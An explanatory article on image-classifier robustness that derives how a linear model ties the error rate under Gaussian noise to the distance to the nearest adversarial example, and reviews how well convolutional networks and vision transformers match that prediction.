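# Predicting adversarial distance from error rates in Gaussian noise: the linear-model argument and its limits

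## What do the noise error rate and the adversarial distance measure?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic, using many labelled pictures. These networks do well on ordinary photographs and worse on photographs with random noise, the grain seen in pictures taken in poor light. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice.

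Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a network's failures in noise and under attack are closely related. The noise error rate is the share of noisy copies of a picture that the network gets wrong, and the adversarial distance is the size of the smallest deliberate change to the picture that fools it. Both describe one network at one picture, and the paper argues that the noise error rate gives a fair idea of the adversarial distance.

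### Pictures as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. These numbers, commonly scaled to between 0 and 1, are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, just as two numbers give a point on a map. The number of coordinates is the input dimension, n.

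The size of a change to an image is the Euclidean distance its point moves, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its coordinates. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of 1. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.01, which nobody would see, moves it by about 0.55.

A classifier assigns a class to every point in this space, including the vast majority, which look like television static. The decision boundary is the surface that separates regions assigned to different classes. The error set, E, is the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Near a correctly classified picture of a cat, E consists of the points that the classifier does not label "cat", so the edge of E closest to the picture is part of the decision boundary.

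### The noise error rate

A noisy copy of an image has an independent random number added to every coordinate. Each number is drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The noise error rate, μ, is the probability that a noisy copy of a given image falls in the error set. If μ is 0.01, the network gets one noisy copy in a hundred wrong.

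The noise error rate describes a network's behavior around a single image, whereas ordinary test error is the share of clean test images that the network misclassifies. The noise error rate can be above zero even when the network labels the clean image correctly and with high confidence. It also varies from image to image. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, Gilmer and colleagues found that about 40% of test images had a noise error rate of at least one in a thousand.

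The function Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable, meaning a draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below t. So Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into t, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. For a classifier with a flat boundary between two classes, one can calculate the adversarial distance from the noise error rate using only Φ⁻¹ and the noise level.

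Noisy copies lie far from the original, at a distance of about σ√n in n dimensions, because each coordinate adds σ² on average to the squared distance. With thousands of independent contributions, the total hardly varies, so nearly all the copies lie close to a sphere of that radius. At σ = 0.1, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is about 5.54 from the clean one.

### The adversarial distance

The adversarial distance, d, is the Euclidean distance from a clean image to the nearest point of the error set. If the network misclassifies the clean image, d is zero. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, which equals d when the network classifies the clean image correctly.

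Most published evaluations report a coarser measure than adversarial distance. They set a budget, which is the largest perturbation allowed, and report the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) point out in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* that this score can be the same for networks with very different adversarial distances. A network that withstands perturbations up to just below the budget on every image scores 0%, as does a network with no robustness at all.

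### Who decides what counts as an error?

Both definitions need correct labels for altered images that no person has labelled. Gilmer and colleagues assume that a clean image's label remains correct for its perturbed copies, a common assumption in work on noise and other corruptions.

For small changes this is hardly controversial. The same paper shows pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at various distances from the original, and at distances under 5 the changes are almost imperceptible. This was a fairly hard test, because the perturbations came from a search for the greatest loss of visual similarity at each distance, according to a standard numerical measure.

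Larger changes can alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet goldfinch replaced by a pineapple, at a distance of 19 from the original photograph, and a hermit crab replaced by a strawberry, at a distance of 22. Random noise of the same length leaves each animal visible. Whether the label survives therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its length, and random directions damage a picture's content much less than chosen ones.

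The safe range also depends on the dataset. In MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Even if each of those pixels went from black to white, the distance would be under 4.5, which is less than the distance that leaves an ImageNet photograph looking untouched.

Where the assumption fails, the definition miscounts errors in two ways. It puts the pineapple picture in the error set even when a network correctly answers "pineapple", and it treats a network as robust for wrongly continuing to answer "goldfinch". Tramèr and colleagues found the second problem in an MNIST network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, its answer could not change as long as no pixel moved by more than 0.4. On pictures that they altered by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human labellers only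 12% of the time. Noise heavy enough to hide the object also makes the original label doubtful. These problems matter little for photographs at distances well below 1, which is where attacks typically find errors on ordinary networks.

### Why one can be counted and the other must be found

The noise error rate can be estimated simply by running the network on 10,000 noisy copies of an input and counting the wrong answers. If the true rate is 1%, the count will be near 100, give or take 10 or so. This precision is the same whether the input has 3 dimensions or 3,072. The procedure requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings. Gilmer and colleagues recommend test error in noise as a measure for proposed defences partly because it is computationally tractable.

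The adversarial distance is the distance to the nearest error in any direction, and random sampling is nearly useless for finding it. Noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1 all land about 5.54 from the original, so they don't directly test for errors at a distance of 0.2. Lowering the noise level brings the copies closer, but then almost none of them are errors. Checking every direction is also impossible, because choosing just "up" or "down" for each of the image's coordinates gives 2 to the power 3,072 combinations.

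Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, studied networks built from addition, multiplication by constants and max(x, 0), a very common design. They proved that deciding whether such a network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. Gilmer and colleagues judged an exact computation infeasible for the networks in their experiments and searched for nearby errors instead.

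### Two search methods

The search they used is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues popularized in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD uses the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer. It computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the picture a small step that way. If the step leads outside the allowed budget around the original, PGD moves the picture back to the nearest point inside (the "projection"). It repeats these steps, often from several random starting points. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD is now the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

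PGD searches for a high loss within a budget, which doesn't necessarily lead to the nearest error. Siedel and colleagues found that the PGD versions in a popular software package continue after the answer has changed and use the whole budget. To measure a distance, one has to stop the attack at the first error or try a range of budgets.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the adversarial distance directly. At each step, its method replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, which makes the boundaries with the other classes flat, and moves the picture straight to the nearest one. It repeats this until the network's answer changes. If the classifier's boundaries really are flat, a single step reaches the nearest boundary point exactly. If they are curved, the method is greedy, and *DeepFool* acknowledges that it may miss the smallest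 perturbation.

### An attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds an error at distance 0.3, then d is at most 0.3, but there could be a closer error that the attack missed, for example at 0.1. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that such attacks seldom miss points with much higher loss, though they acknowledge that isolated points of this kind could exist.

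A weak attack can greatly overestimate the distance to the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector, against 4.7% for the one-step method, about 25 times as much. Part of that gap arises because the one-step method used a single step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

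Current practice is to run many attacks on each image and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) do this in *Adversarial Frontiers* with a pool of minimum-norm attacks, which, like DeepFool, try to make the perturbation as short as possible. Marro and Lombardi tested such pooling on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks small enough for the true distance to be computed exactly, and found that seven attacks together overestimated it by between 2% and 5% on average. This is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on networks many times larger. Certification methods instead prove that no error exists within some radius, which gives a lower bound on the distance.

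An attack gives only an upper bound on the adversarial distance, which limits how well it can test a prediction. Suppose the distance predicted from the noise error rate at some image is 0.2. If an attack finds an error at 0.1, the prediction was too large. If it finds no error closer than 0.4, either the prediction was too small or the attack missed a closer error.

### Training against noise and against attacks

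Two training methods recur in this subject because each targets one of the two quantities. Gaussian augmentation means training on images with Gaussian noise added. Gilmer and colleagues drew a new noise level for each image, between zero and a chosen maximum. Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has perturbed to cause errors. In Mądry and colleagues' version, PGD alters each training image to raise the loss as far as the budget allows, and training then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the altered images.

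### The puzzle

Networks without any such training already handle moderate noise well, yet tiny, deliberately chosen perturbations make them fail. Fawzi and colleagues started from this contrast, and a CIFAR-10 picture in the work of Gilmer and colleagues illustrates its scale. At σ = 0.04, noisy copies of the picture lay about 2.22 from the original, and the network mislabelled only 0.21% of them as "frog". A PGD attack aimed at the same wrong label reached it at a distance of 0.159. The frog region therefore begins at least that close to the picture, but random steps fourteen times as long almost always miss it.

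## How does the noise error rate fix the distance for a linear classifier?

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an image by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total. The points where the total is zero form the decision boundary, which is always flat. It is a line with two coordinates, a plane with three, and just as flat with 3,072. For a correctly classified image, the error set is therefore the half-space on the far side of the boundary.

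For a linear classifier, geometry explains a wide gap between random and deliberate perturbations, like the one around the picture mistaken for a frog. The noise error rate also determines the adversarial distance exactly.

### The derivation

Let w be the list of weights, b the constant and x₀ the clean image. Suppose that the total, w·x₀ + b, is positive and that this gives the right answer. The shortest route to the boundary runs at right angles to it, along a direction known as the normal, which for a linear classifier is the direction of w. Each unit of distance travelled straight toward the boundary lowers the total by ‖w‖, the length of w. The total therefore reaches zero at a distance of

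d = (w·x₀ + b) / ‖w‖.

A noisy copy of the image is x₀ + σz, where z is a list of n independent standard normal variables. The displacement σz has one component along the normal and another parallel to the boundary. The parallel component, however long, doesn't change the image's distance from the boundary. A noisy copy is therefore misclassified exactly when the component along the normal moves it toward the boundary by more than d.

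The noise component along the normal is a weighted sum of the n noise values. The weights are the coordinates of a vector of length 1, so their squares add up to 1. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Each term's variance is σ² times its squared weight, so the total is σ². Vershynin's graduate textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025) reaches the same result from symmetry. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate has the same distribution in every direction, so its spread along the normal is the same as along any single pixel's axis.

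The noise in all n coordinates thus reduces to a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The probability that it crosses a boundary at distance d is

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

and applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below 0.5. At μ = 0.5 the distance is zero and the image sits on the boundary. A correctly classified image can't have an error rate above 0.5 at any noise level, since noise is as likely to move it away from a flat boundary as toward it.

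The distance doesn't depend on the noise level used in the test. If a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, it gets about 12% wrong at σ = 0.2, and both pairs of numbers give a distance of 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues therefore fix the error rate at 1% and look for the noise level that produces it, which makes the distance proportional to the noise level, d = 2.33σ.

Putting any classifier's noise level and error rate into the right-hand side of the formula gives the linear estimate, which is the adversarial distance that a two-class linear classifier with that error rate would have. The estimate is exact only for a single flat boundary, so even a linear classifier with more than two classes can have a different adversarial distance. The same expression also appears in theorems that hold for boundaries of any shape.

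### Many small changes in step

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates the gap between random and deliberate changes with an artificial task. Each picture is a square containing one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also made very slightly brighter in the vertical class and darker in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can sort these pictures perfectly by adding the pixel values, without using the direction of the line.

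A picture of 50 by 50 pixels has n = 2,500. If the brightness shift is 0.002 per pixel, darkening every pixel of a vertical picture by 0.002 brings it to the boundary. This moves the picture by 0.002 × √2,500 = 0.1, which is the adversarial distance. According to the formula, random noise produces an error rate of 1% when σ = 0.1/2.33, or about 0.043, which is more than twenty times the deliberate change to each pixel.

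The difference arises because random noise brightens some pixels and darkens others, and these changes mostly cancel when the classifier adds the pixels up. The sum of 2,500 independent noise values, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of only 50σ. If every pixel moved by σ in the same direction, the sum would change by 2,500σ. Coordinated changes therefore shift the sum 50 times as much as random ones of the same size, and 50 is the square root of the number of pixels.

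### What the input dimension changes

Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the formula with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The calculation doesn't use the number of dimensions, so the distance is the same for an input with three coordinates as for a CIFAR-10 image.

The typical length of the noise, σ√n, grows with the dimension, from 0.17 in three dimensions to 5.54 in 3,072. For the CIFAR-10 image, the nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. At an error rate of 1%, the ratio of the noise length to the distance of the nearest error is √n/2.33, so it doubles each time the number of coordinates quadruples. Higher image resolution widens the gap between random and deliberate perturbations even if the boundary stays at the same distance.

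In the three-dimensional case, the nearest error, at 0.23, is farther away than a typical noisy copy, at 0.17. Errors still occur because the length of the noise varies from copy to copy. About 14% of the copies land more than 0.23 from the original, and roughly one in fourteen of those falls beyond the boundary, which gives an error rate of 1%. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.07 in both cases, which is large relative to 0.17 but very small relative to 5.54.

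### A flat cut through a sphere

When n is large, the noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n, and the formula matches a simple geometric picture. (The main text of Gilmer and colleagues' paper gives the radius as σ, but the caption to their diagram is correct.) A flat boundary cuts a cap off this sphere. The noise error rate is the fraction of the sphere's surface that lies in the cap, and the adversarial distance is the distance from the sphere's centre to the boundary.

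On an ordinary globe, a polar cap with 1% of the surface has its edge at a latitude of 78.5 degrees, and the flat cut that removes it is 98% of the way from the centre to the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a cut that removes 1% of the surface is only 4.2% of the way out, at a "latitude" of 2.4 degrees. Almost all of this sphere's surface is near the equator. A band reaching 2.4 degrees to either side contains 98% of it, while the same band on a globe contains about 4%.

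A point's height above the equator is one of its n = 3,072 coordinates, and the squares of all the coordinates add up to the square of the radius. The size of a typical coordinate is therefore about 1/√n of the radius. For a sphere of radius σ√n, that is σ, the same spread along the normal as in the derivation.

Vershynin proves that the distribution of heights of random points on such a sphere approaches a Gaussian as the dimension grows, so the cap's share of the surface approaches Φ(−d/σ). At n = 3,072, the sphere and the formula place the 1% cut at almost exactly the same distance. In three dimensions they disagree, because a sphere of radius 0.17 can't reach a boundary at 0.23. The formula is still exact there, but a sphere poorly describes where the noisy copies land.

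### How slowly the distance grows

At a fixed noise level, large reductions in the error rate increase the distance to the nearest error only slightly. The last column of this table shows how many times farther a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is from the clean image than the nearest error is.

| Noise error rate (μ) | d/σ | d at σ = 0.1 | Distance of a typical noisy copy, divided by d (n = 3,072) |
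|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 | 18 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.37 | 15 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.48 | 12 |

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% adds about 1.04σ to the distance. The next tenfold cut adds 0.76σ, and the one after that 0.63σ. At a 1% error rate, the distance is 0.23. Doubling it to 0.47 requires an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, some 6,000 times lower, and tripling it requires about 1.5 in a trillion.

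The height of the bell curve at t standard deviations from the centre is proportional to exp(−t²/2). Because t is squared, the tail shrinks faster and faster as the boundary moves outward, so the distance to the boundary grows only roughly as the square root of the logarithm of 1/μ. Even if a linear classifier makes no errors in 10,000 noisy copies of an input, its nearest error could easily be fifteen times closer to the input than those copies are.

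The distance depends much more on the noise level than on the error rate. A classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.2 has twice the adversarial distance of one with the same error rate at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.1, the doubled distance would correspond to an error rate of 1.6 in a million, which takes millions of noisy copies to measure.

For ImageNet, Gilmer and colleagues remark that even at σ = 0.6, which is very heavy noise, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. The formula gives a stricter limit of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, because a distance of 5 is 8.33 times the noise level. At that rate, a computer classifying a million noisy copies per second would take around 800 years, on average, to find one error.

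Changes of length 5 are still almost invisible in an ImageNet photograph, so robustness to them is a modest standard, but real networks fall far short of it. Gilmer and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian augmentation. It misclassified about 40% of test images with noise at σ = 0.6, compared with 27% of clean ones. They concluded that a network with substantial robustness on ImageNet would probably need to classify images almost perfectly in heavy noise, unless its boundary was far from flat.

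### The earlier square-root result

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard had already proved in 2015 that a linear classifier's robustness to random perturbations and its worst-case robustness differ by a factor proportional to √n. They drew random perturbations from a sphere and asked how large its radius could be before more than a chosen share, ε, of them changed the classifier's answer.

Their proof uses the spherical cap. A random perturbation of length r changes the answer when its component along the normal exceeds d, and the probability of this is the cap's share of the sphere. A standard bound limits that share to at most 2 exp(−nd²/2r²). Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for r gives a length that is certainly safe:

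r = d√n / √(2 ln(2/ε)).

A lower bound on the cap's size gives a limit in the other direction. For ε = 1%, the two bounds place the tolerable length of random noise between 0.31 and 1.07 times d√n. For large n, the Gaussian formula gives the precise multiple, 1/2.33, or about 0.43. The theorem established how the gap grows with dimension, and the formula adds its exact size for each error rate.

The same paper reports measurements on real images to compare with this figure. Fawzi and colleagues trained linear support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, on two tasks, after scaling every image to length 1. For telling handwritten 4s from 5s in MNIST, the average adversarial distance was 0.08, while random perturbations could reach a length of 0.97 before 1% of them changed the classifier's answer. For telling airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.04 and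 0.94. In both tasks, the classifier tolerated random noise almost as large as the image.

The measured ratios are about 12 for MNIST and 23.5 for CIFAR-10. The formula √n/2.33 predicts 12.0 for MNIST, whose images have 784 coordinates, and 23.8 for CIFAR-10. The agreement is very close, although the measured ratios are rough because the published distances have only two decimal places. Since the classifiers were linear, the agreement mainly confirms that the measurements worked. The results also show that a large gap between random and adversarial robustness can occur without a neural network or an accurate classifier. The classifier for airplanes and automobiles got 21.3% of its clean test images wrong.

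A year later, *Robustness of classifiers* extended the square-root rule to attacks with limited freedom. Suppose an attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions out of n. The part of the normal that lies within those directions typically has length √(m/n), so the attacker must move √(n/m) times the true adversarial distance d. With 1% of the directions available, the nearest reachable error is about 10d away. In the CIFAR-10 example that would be about 2.3, which is less than half the length of typical noise at σ = 0.1.

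### Noise that favours some directions

All these results assume noise that is equally strong in every direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) also studies Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than others, as when neighbouring pixels tend to brighten or darken together. Such noise affects a linear classifier's error rate only through its standard deviation along the normal. The derivation still works with this value in place of σ, but the √n gap may grow, shrink or vanish.

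For the classifier that adds up pixel values, noise that brightens or darkens the whole picture evenly by a random amount lies entirely along the normal, so nothing cancels. An error rate of 1% then corresponds to noise with a typical length of 0.043, less than the adversarial distance of 0.1. If instead every brightened pixel comes with another that darkens by the same amount, the total never changes, and the classifier makes no errors however strong the noise is. Franceschi and colleagues expect most boundaries to fall between these extremes, with a normal that isn't specially aligned with the noise. For those boundaries, the factor is again of the order of √n.

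## Do neural networks match the linear prediction?

A neural network's decision boundary can bend, and with ten or a thousand classes it consists of many pieces, so the derivation for linear classifiers doesn't guarantee that −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is close to the network's adversarial distance. Gilmer and colleagues measured both quantities on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that they roughly agree.

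### The 1% experiment

The comparison used two measurements for each test image. The first was the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. The second was the distance d from the clean image to the nearest error that PGD found. For a two-class linear classifier, every such pair would fall on the line d = 2.33σ.

The test can cover both fragile and sturdy images because it fixes the error rate at 1% and varies the noise, which is faint for fragile images and heavy for sturdy ones. At a single noise level, many images would have produced too few errors to count.

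The CIFAR-10 networks were wide residual networks, and the ImageNet networks were Inception v3. Both designs use convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the image. For each dataset, the comparison includes networks trained in the ordinary way and networks trained with Gaussian augmentation. For CIFAR-10, it also includes the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues released.

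Each point in the published plots shows the median noise level and median distance for 50 images, with bars from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The plots cut off distances at 1 because that was the attack's budget.

Most of the points lie near the line. The adversarially trained network departs from it most, and its errors are farther away than the linear model predicts from its error rate in noise. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that nearby errors appear "at the same distance scales we would expect from a linear model". This claim is about the rough size of the distances, and the plots support it well.

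Even rough agreement is informative, because the misclassified noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 24 times as far from the image as the predicted nearest error. Without the formula, we could conclude from those copies only that the nearest error is no farther away than they are.

### How much can the plots show?

PGD gives only an upper bound on the adversarial distance, so a point above the line could reflect a failed attack. A real departure is more likely for the adversarially trained network, because Gilmer and colleagues knew of no other published defence whose robustness figures had been confirmed by a third party. The cut-off at 1 also makes the departure look smaller than it is, because an image whose nearest error is 1.5 away counts as 1. Predictions above 1, which correspond to noise levels above 0.43, can't be tested.

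Grouping hides the scatter between individual images. Suppose the formula predicts 0.2 for all 50 images in a group, while their actual distances range from 0.1 to 0.4, with half below 0.2. The median falls on the line even though some predictions are wrong by a factor of two. The percentile bars show some of this spread, but they leave out about half of the images.

Predictions for single images can be inaccurate even when many groups fall on a clear line. If distances vary twentyfold across a test set, errors of a factor of two still leave an obvious upward trend. Predictions with errors that large could separate very fragile images from very sturdy ones, but they couldn't reliably rank two images with distances of 0.20 and 0.25.

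### Slices through image space

The same paper includes pictures of the boundary. Each shows a plane through a clean image, a noisy copy that the network got wrong and an error found by PGD. Gilmer and colleagues ran the network on a grid of points in each plane and coloured each point by the class it received.

In the two slices in the main text, the boundary resembles the edge of a half-space. It passes close to the clean image and stays fairly straight out to the distance of the noisy copies. Each plane contains an adversarial example, so a nearby boundary was certain to appear. But the slices also show that the adversarial example and the misclassified noisy image lie in the same region, which the choice of plane did not guarantee. Each slice covers only two dimensions, and a boundary that is straight in one plane can bend in others.

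One of these slices shows the CIFAR-10 picture mistaken for a frog, and the numbers in the preprint's caption are inconsistent. The caption gives an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 and a predicted distance of 0.081, but Φ⁻¹(0.0021) is about −2.86, so the formula gives 0.115. An error rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the likely cause is a misplaced decimal point, either in the printed rate or in the calculation. PGD found a "frog" error at a distance of 0.159, which is 1.4 times the corrected prediction and about twice the printed one.

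The other slice comes from ImageNet. The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to one particular wrong class, but a targeted attack, which aims for a chosen class, reached that class at 0.189. The true distance can't exceed 0.189, so the prediction was at least 30% too large.

An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, found an error only 0.024 from the same image. This doesn't contradict the prediction of 0.246, which was based only on the noisy copies that landed in one class and so estimates only the distance to that class. Predicting the distance to the nearest error of any kind requires the total error rate. That total is at least as high as the rate for any single class, so the predicted distance is never longer.

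A flat boundary at 0.024 would be about a tenth as far away as the predicted one. If the class-specific error rate was between one in a million and 1%, noise of the same strength would carry between 32% and 41% of the copies across the nearer boundary. An overall error rate of 32% to 41% would therefore fit the formula, whereas a much lower one would mean that the nearest boundary bends away or that its error region is narrow.

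The paper's appendix includes another set of slices, all through one CIFAR-10 image, with a noise level of 0.05 and an error rate of about 1.7%. From these values, the formula predicts a distance of 0.106. The closest error PGD found was at 0.12.

| Image | Linear estimate | Nearest error found by PGD | Found distance divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "frog" errors only | 0.115 (printed as 0.081) | 0.159 | 1.4 (or 2.0) |
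| CIFAR-10, appendix | 0.106 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet, one wrong class only | 0.246 | 0.189 | 0.8 |

These illustrations aren't a random sample, so they can't establish a typical error, but they show what "near the line" can mean for a single image.

### Slices that look different

Some of the appendix slices look much less like the simple picture. One passes through the clean image and two misclassified noisy copies. In that slice, the boundary never comes close to the clean image, and both noisy copies lie just beyond the boundary. A nearby flat boundary would produce the same view, so the slice is not evidence against one.

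At σ = 0.05, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 2.77 from the original. If the boundary is flat and 0.106 from the clean image, a typical misclassified copy has moved about 0.124 along the normal, and the rest of its movement is parallel to the boundary. A plane through the clean image and two such copies is therefore nearly parallel to the boundary. Within that plane, the nearest boundary point would be about 1.7 from the clean image, 16 times the true distance, and the misclassified copies would lie only about 0.3 past the boundary.

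A plane in two completely random directions contains even less of the normal. Under the square-root rule for attacks with limited directions, the nearest boundary point in such a plane is around 4 away, farther than the typical noisy copy. Many slices through a network's input space can therefore look safe even when an adversarial example is 0.12 away.

Another slice uses the average of many misclassified noisy copies. If the errors fill a half-space, any average of errors is also an error, because the straight line between two points on one side of a flat boundary never crosses it. Averaging also cancels most of the noise parallel to the boundary. The network misclassified the averaged image, which was 0.33 from the original. With a flat boundary, the distance would be about 0.124 for unlimited copies and about 0.30 for 100 copies, so leftover noise could account for most of the difference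 between 0.33 and 0.124.

One slice, in which the PGD error and the random error belonged to different wrong classes, did not resemble a single half-space. The nearest error and the errors that noise usually reaches can lie in separate regions, and then the noise error rate may indicate little about the nearest error.

### Tests on other networks

Franceschi and colleagues had run a similar comparison a year earlier, in the opposite direction. They used DeepFool to estimate the adversarial distance and predicted from it how much random noise a network could tolerate. They drew the noise uniformly from a ball and measured the radius at which 1.5% of the noisy copies changed the network's answer.

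They set one constant in their rule using a linear classifier for MNIST digits, then applied it unchanged to VGG-19, a convolutional network, on 200 ImageNet images. The rule's predictions were accurate for noise drawn from Euclidean balls and from balls in other norms. For Euclidean balls, the rule allows noise of about 0.51√n times the adversarial distance, close to the 0.46√n that the Gaussian formula gives at that error rate. This supports the linear prediction for a different network, attack and kind of noise, although the published comparison again summarises many images together.

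Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report a less favourable result in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained small convolutional networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each image on which an attack succeeded, they found the smallest change in the attack's direction that caused an error, then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times that size. In a typical pair of classes, at least one random perturbation caused an error for about 41% of these images.

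The linear model badly underestimates the error rate. If the boundary were flat and at the attack's distance, perturbations drawn from a ball with a radius ten times that distance would cross it about 1.5 times in a hundred million. At that rate, 2,000 attempts per image would find an error for roughly one image in 30,000.

The linear prediction is much more accurate for distances than for error rates. If every image had the same error rate, a rate of about one in 3,800 would explain the 41%. A flat boundary with that rate would lie at 0.63 times the distance the attack found. Distance changes so slowly with the error rate that the formula can give a reasonable distance even where a predicted error rate is wrong by a factor of thousands. The attack may also have overestimated the distance by searching along only one direction, so the true boundary could be closer to the flat prediction.

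For a few images the mismatch is much larger. With random perturbations of up to five times the attack's size, 2.6% of the attackable CIFAR-10 images still produced an error. If the boundary were flat, an error rate of one in 2,000 at five times the attack's size would place it at only 0.3 times the distance at which the attack found an error. Either the attack did very poorly on these images or their boundaries were far from flat.

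Sutton and colleagues emphasise that large random perturbations mostly fail to reveal adversarial examples. This is compatible with using noise to predict them, mainly because the prediction relies on much larger noise. With a flat boundary, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the adversarial distance to cause 1% errors on CIFAR-10, and about 166 times as long on ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. With random perturbations of up to ten times the attack's size, only 2.5% of attackable ImageNet images produced an error on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. The 1% experiment instead raises the noise level until errors are common enough to count.

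### Predictions for single images

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, predicted noise error rates for individual images. For each wrong class, they took the gap between the network's score for its current answer and its score for that class, and divided it by how steeply the gap changes as the image moves. This gives the distance at which the two scores would meet if the network were linear. They combined the distances for all the wrong classes, allowing for noise that crosses several boundaries at once.

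Compared with counts from 10,000 noisy copies per image, these predictions were accurate for a CIFAR-10 residual network at low noise levels and became worse as the noise grew. Averaging the scores over noisy copies before measuring the slope gave better predictions. The slope at the clean image therefore isn't always the slope that matters at the scale of the noise.

The accuracy at low noise is weaker evidence than it appears, because when the network gets nearly every noisy copy right, any method that predicts almost no errors will have a small absolute error. Han and colleagues note that even the network's ordinary confidence score, which ignores the noise level, did well there. A predicted error rate of 0.01% would differ from a true rate of 0.1% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the linear model's distance estimates from those two rates would differ by 20%. The study also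 compared predicted error rates only with actual error rates, so it didn't test whether an attack finds an error at the predicted distance.

The relation also seems to vary from image to image. *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries* (2024) examines how the share of an image's altered copies that keep their class relates to its margin, the distance to the boundary in the network's latent space (its internal representation of the image). If noise spreads differently in that space around two images, the same share can correspond to different margins. The spread varied most between images when the alteration was Gaussian noise. This is a reason to distrust precise rankings of single images by their noise error rates, but it can't be used to calculate the size of the formula's error, because a margin in latent space isn't an adversarial distance between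 images.

### Vision transformers and newer models

The networks in the 1% experiment were convolutional. Many later image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) found a difference between the two types of network that matters for measuring distances.

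In one experiment, researchers moved ImageNet images in small, equal steps along a fixed direction, computed from the gradient of the loss at the clean image. In two convolutional networks, the internal representation also moved in a nearly straight line. In two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, its path often curved sharply during the early steps. The decision boundary then seemed farther away than in the convolutional networks, even though the transformers' predictions had lower confidence.

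Much of that extra distance came from the search method. When Kim and colleagues added a small random perturbation to an image before choosing the attack direction, Swin-T usually reached a boundary after a much shorter distance. In their example images, the total perturbation, including the random step, was also smaller. An attack that relies on the slope at the clean image can therefore make a transformer look more robust than it is. In a plot like that of Gilmer and colleagues, the overestimated distances would move points above the line and look like a failure of the linear prediction.

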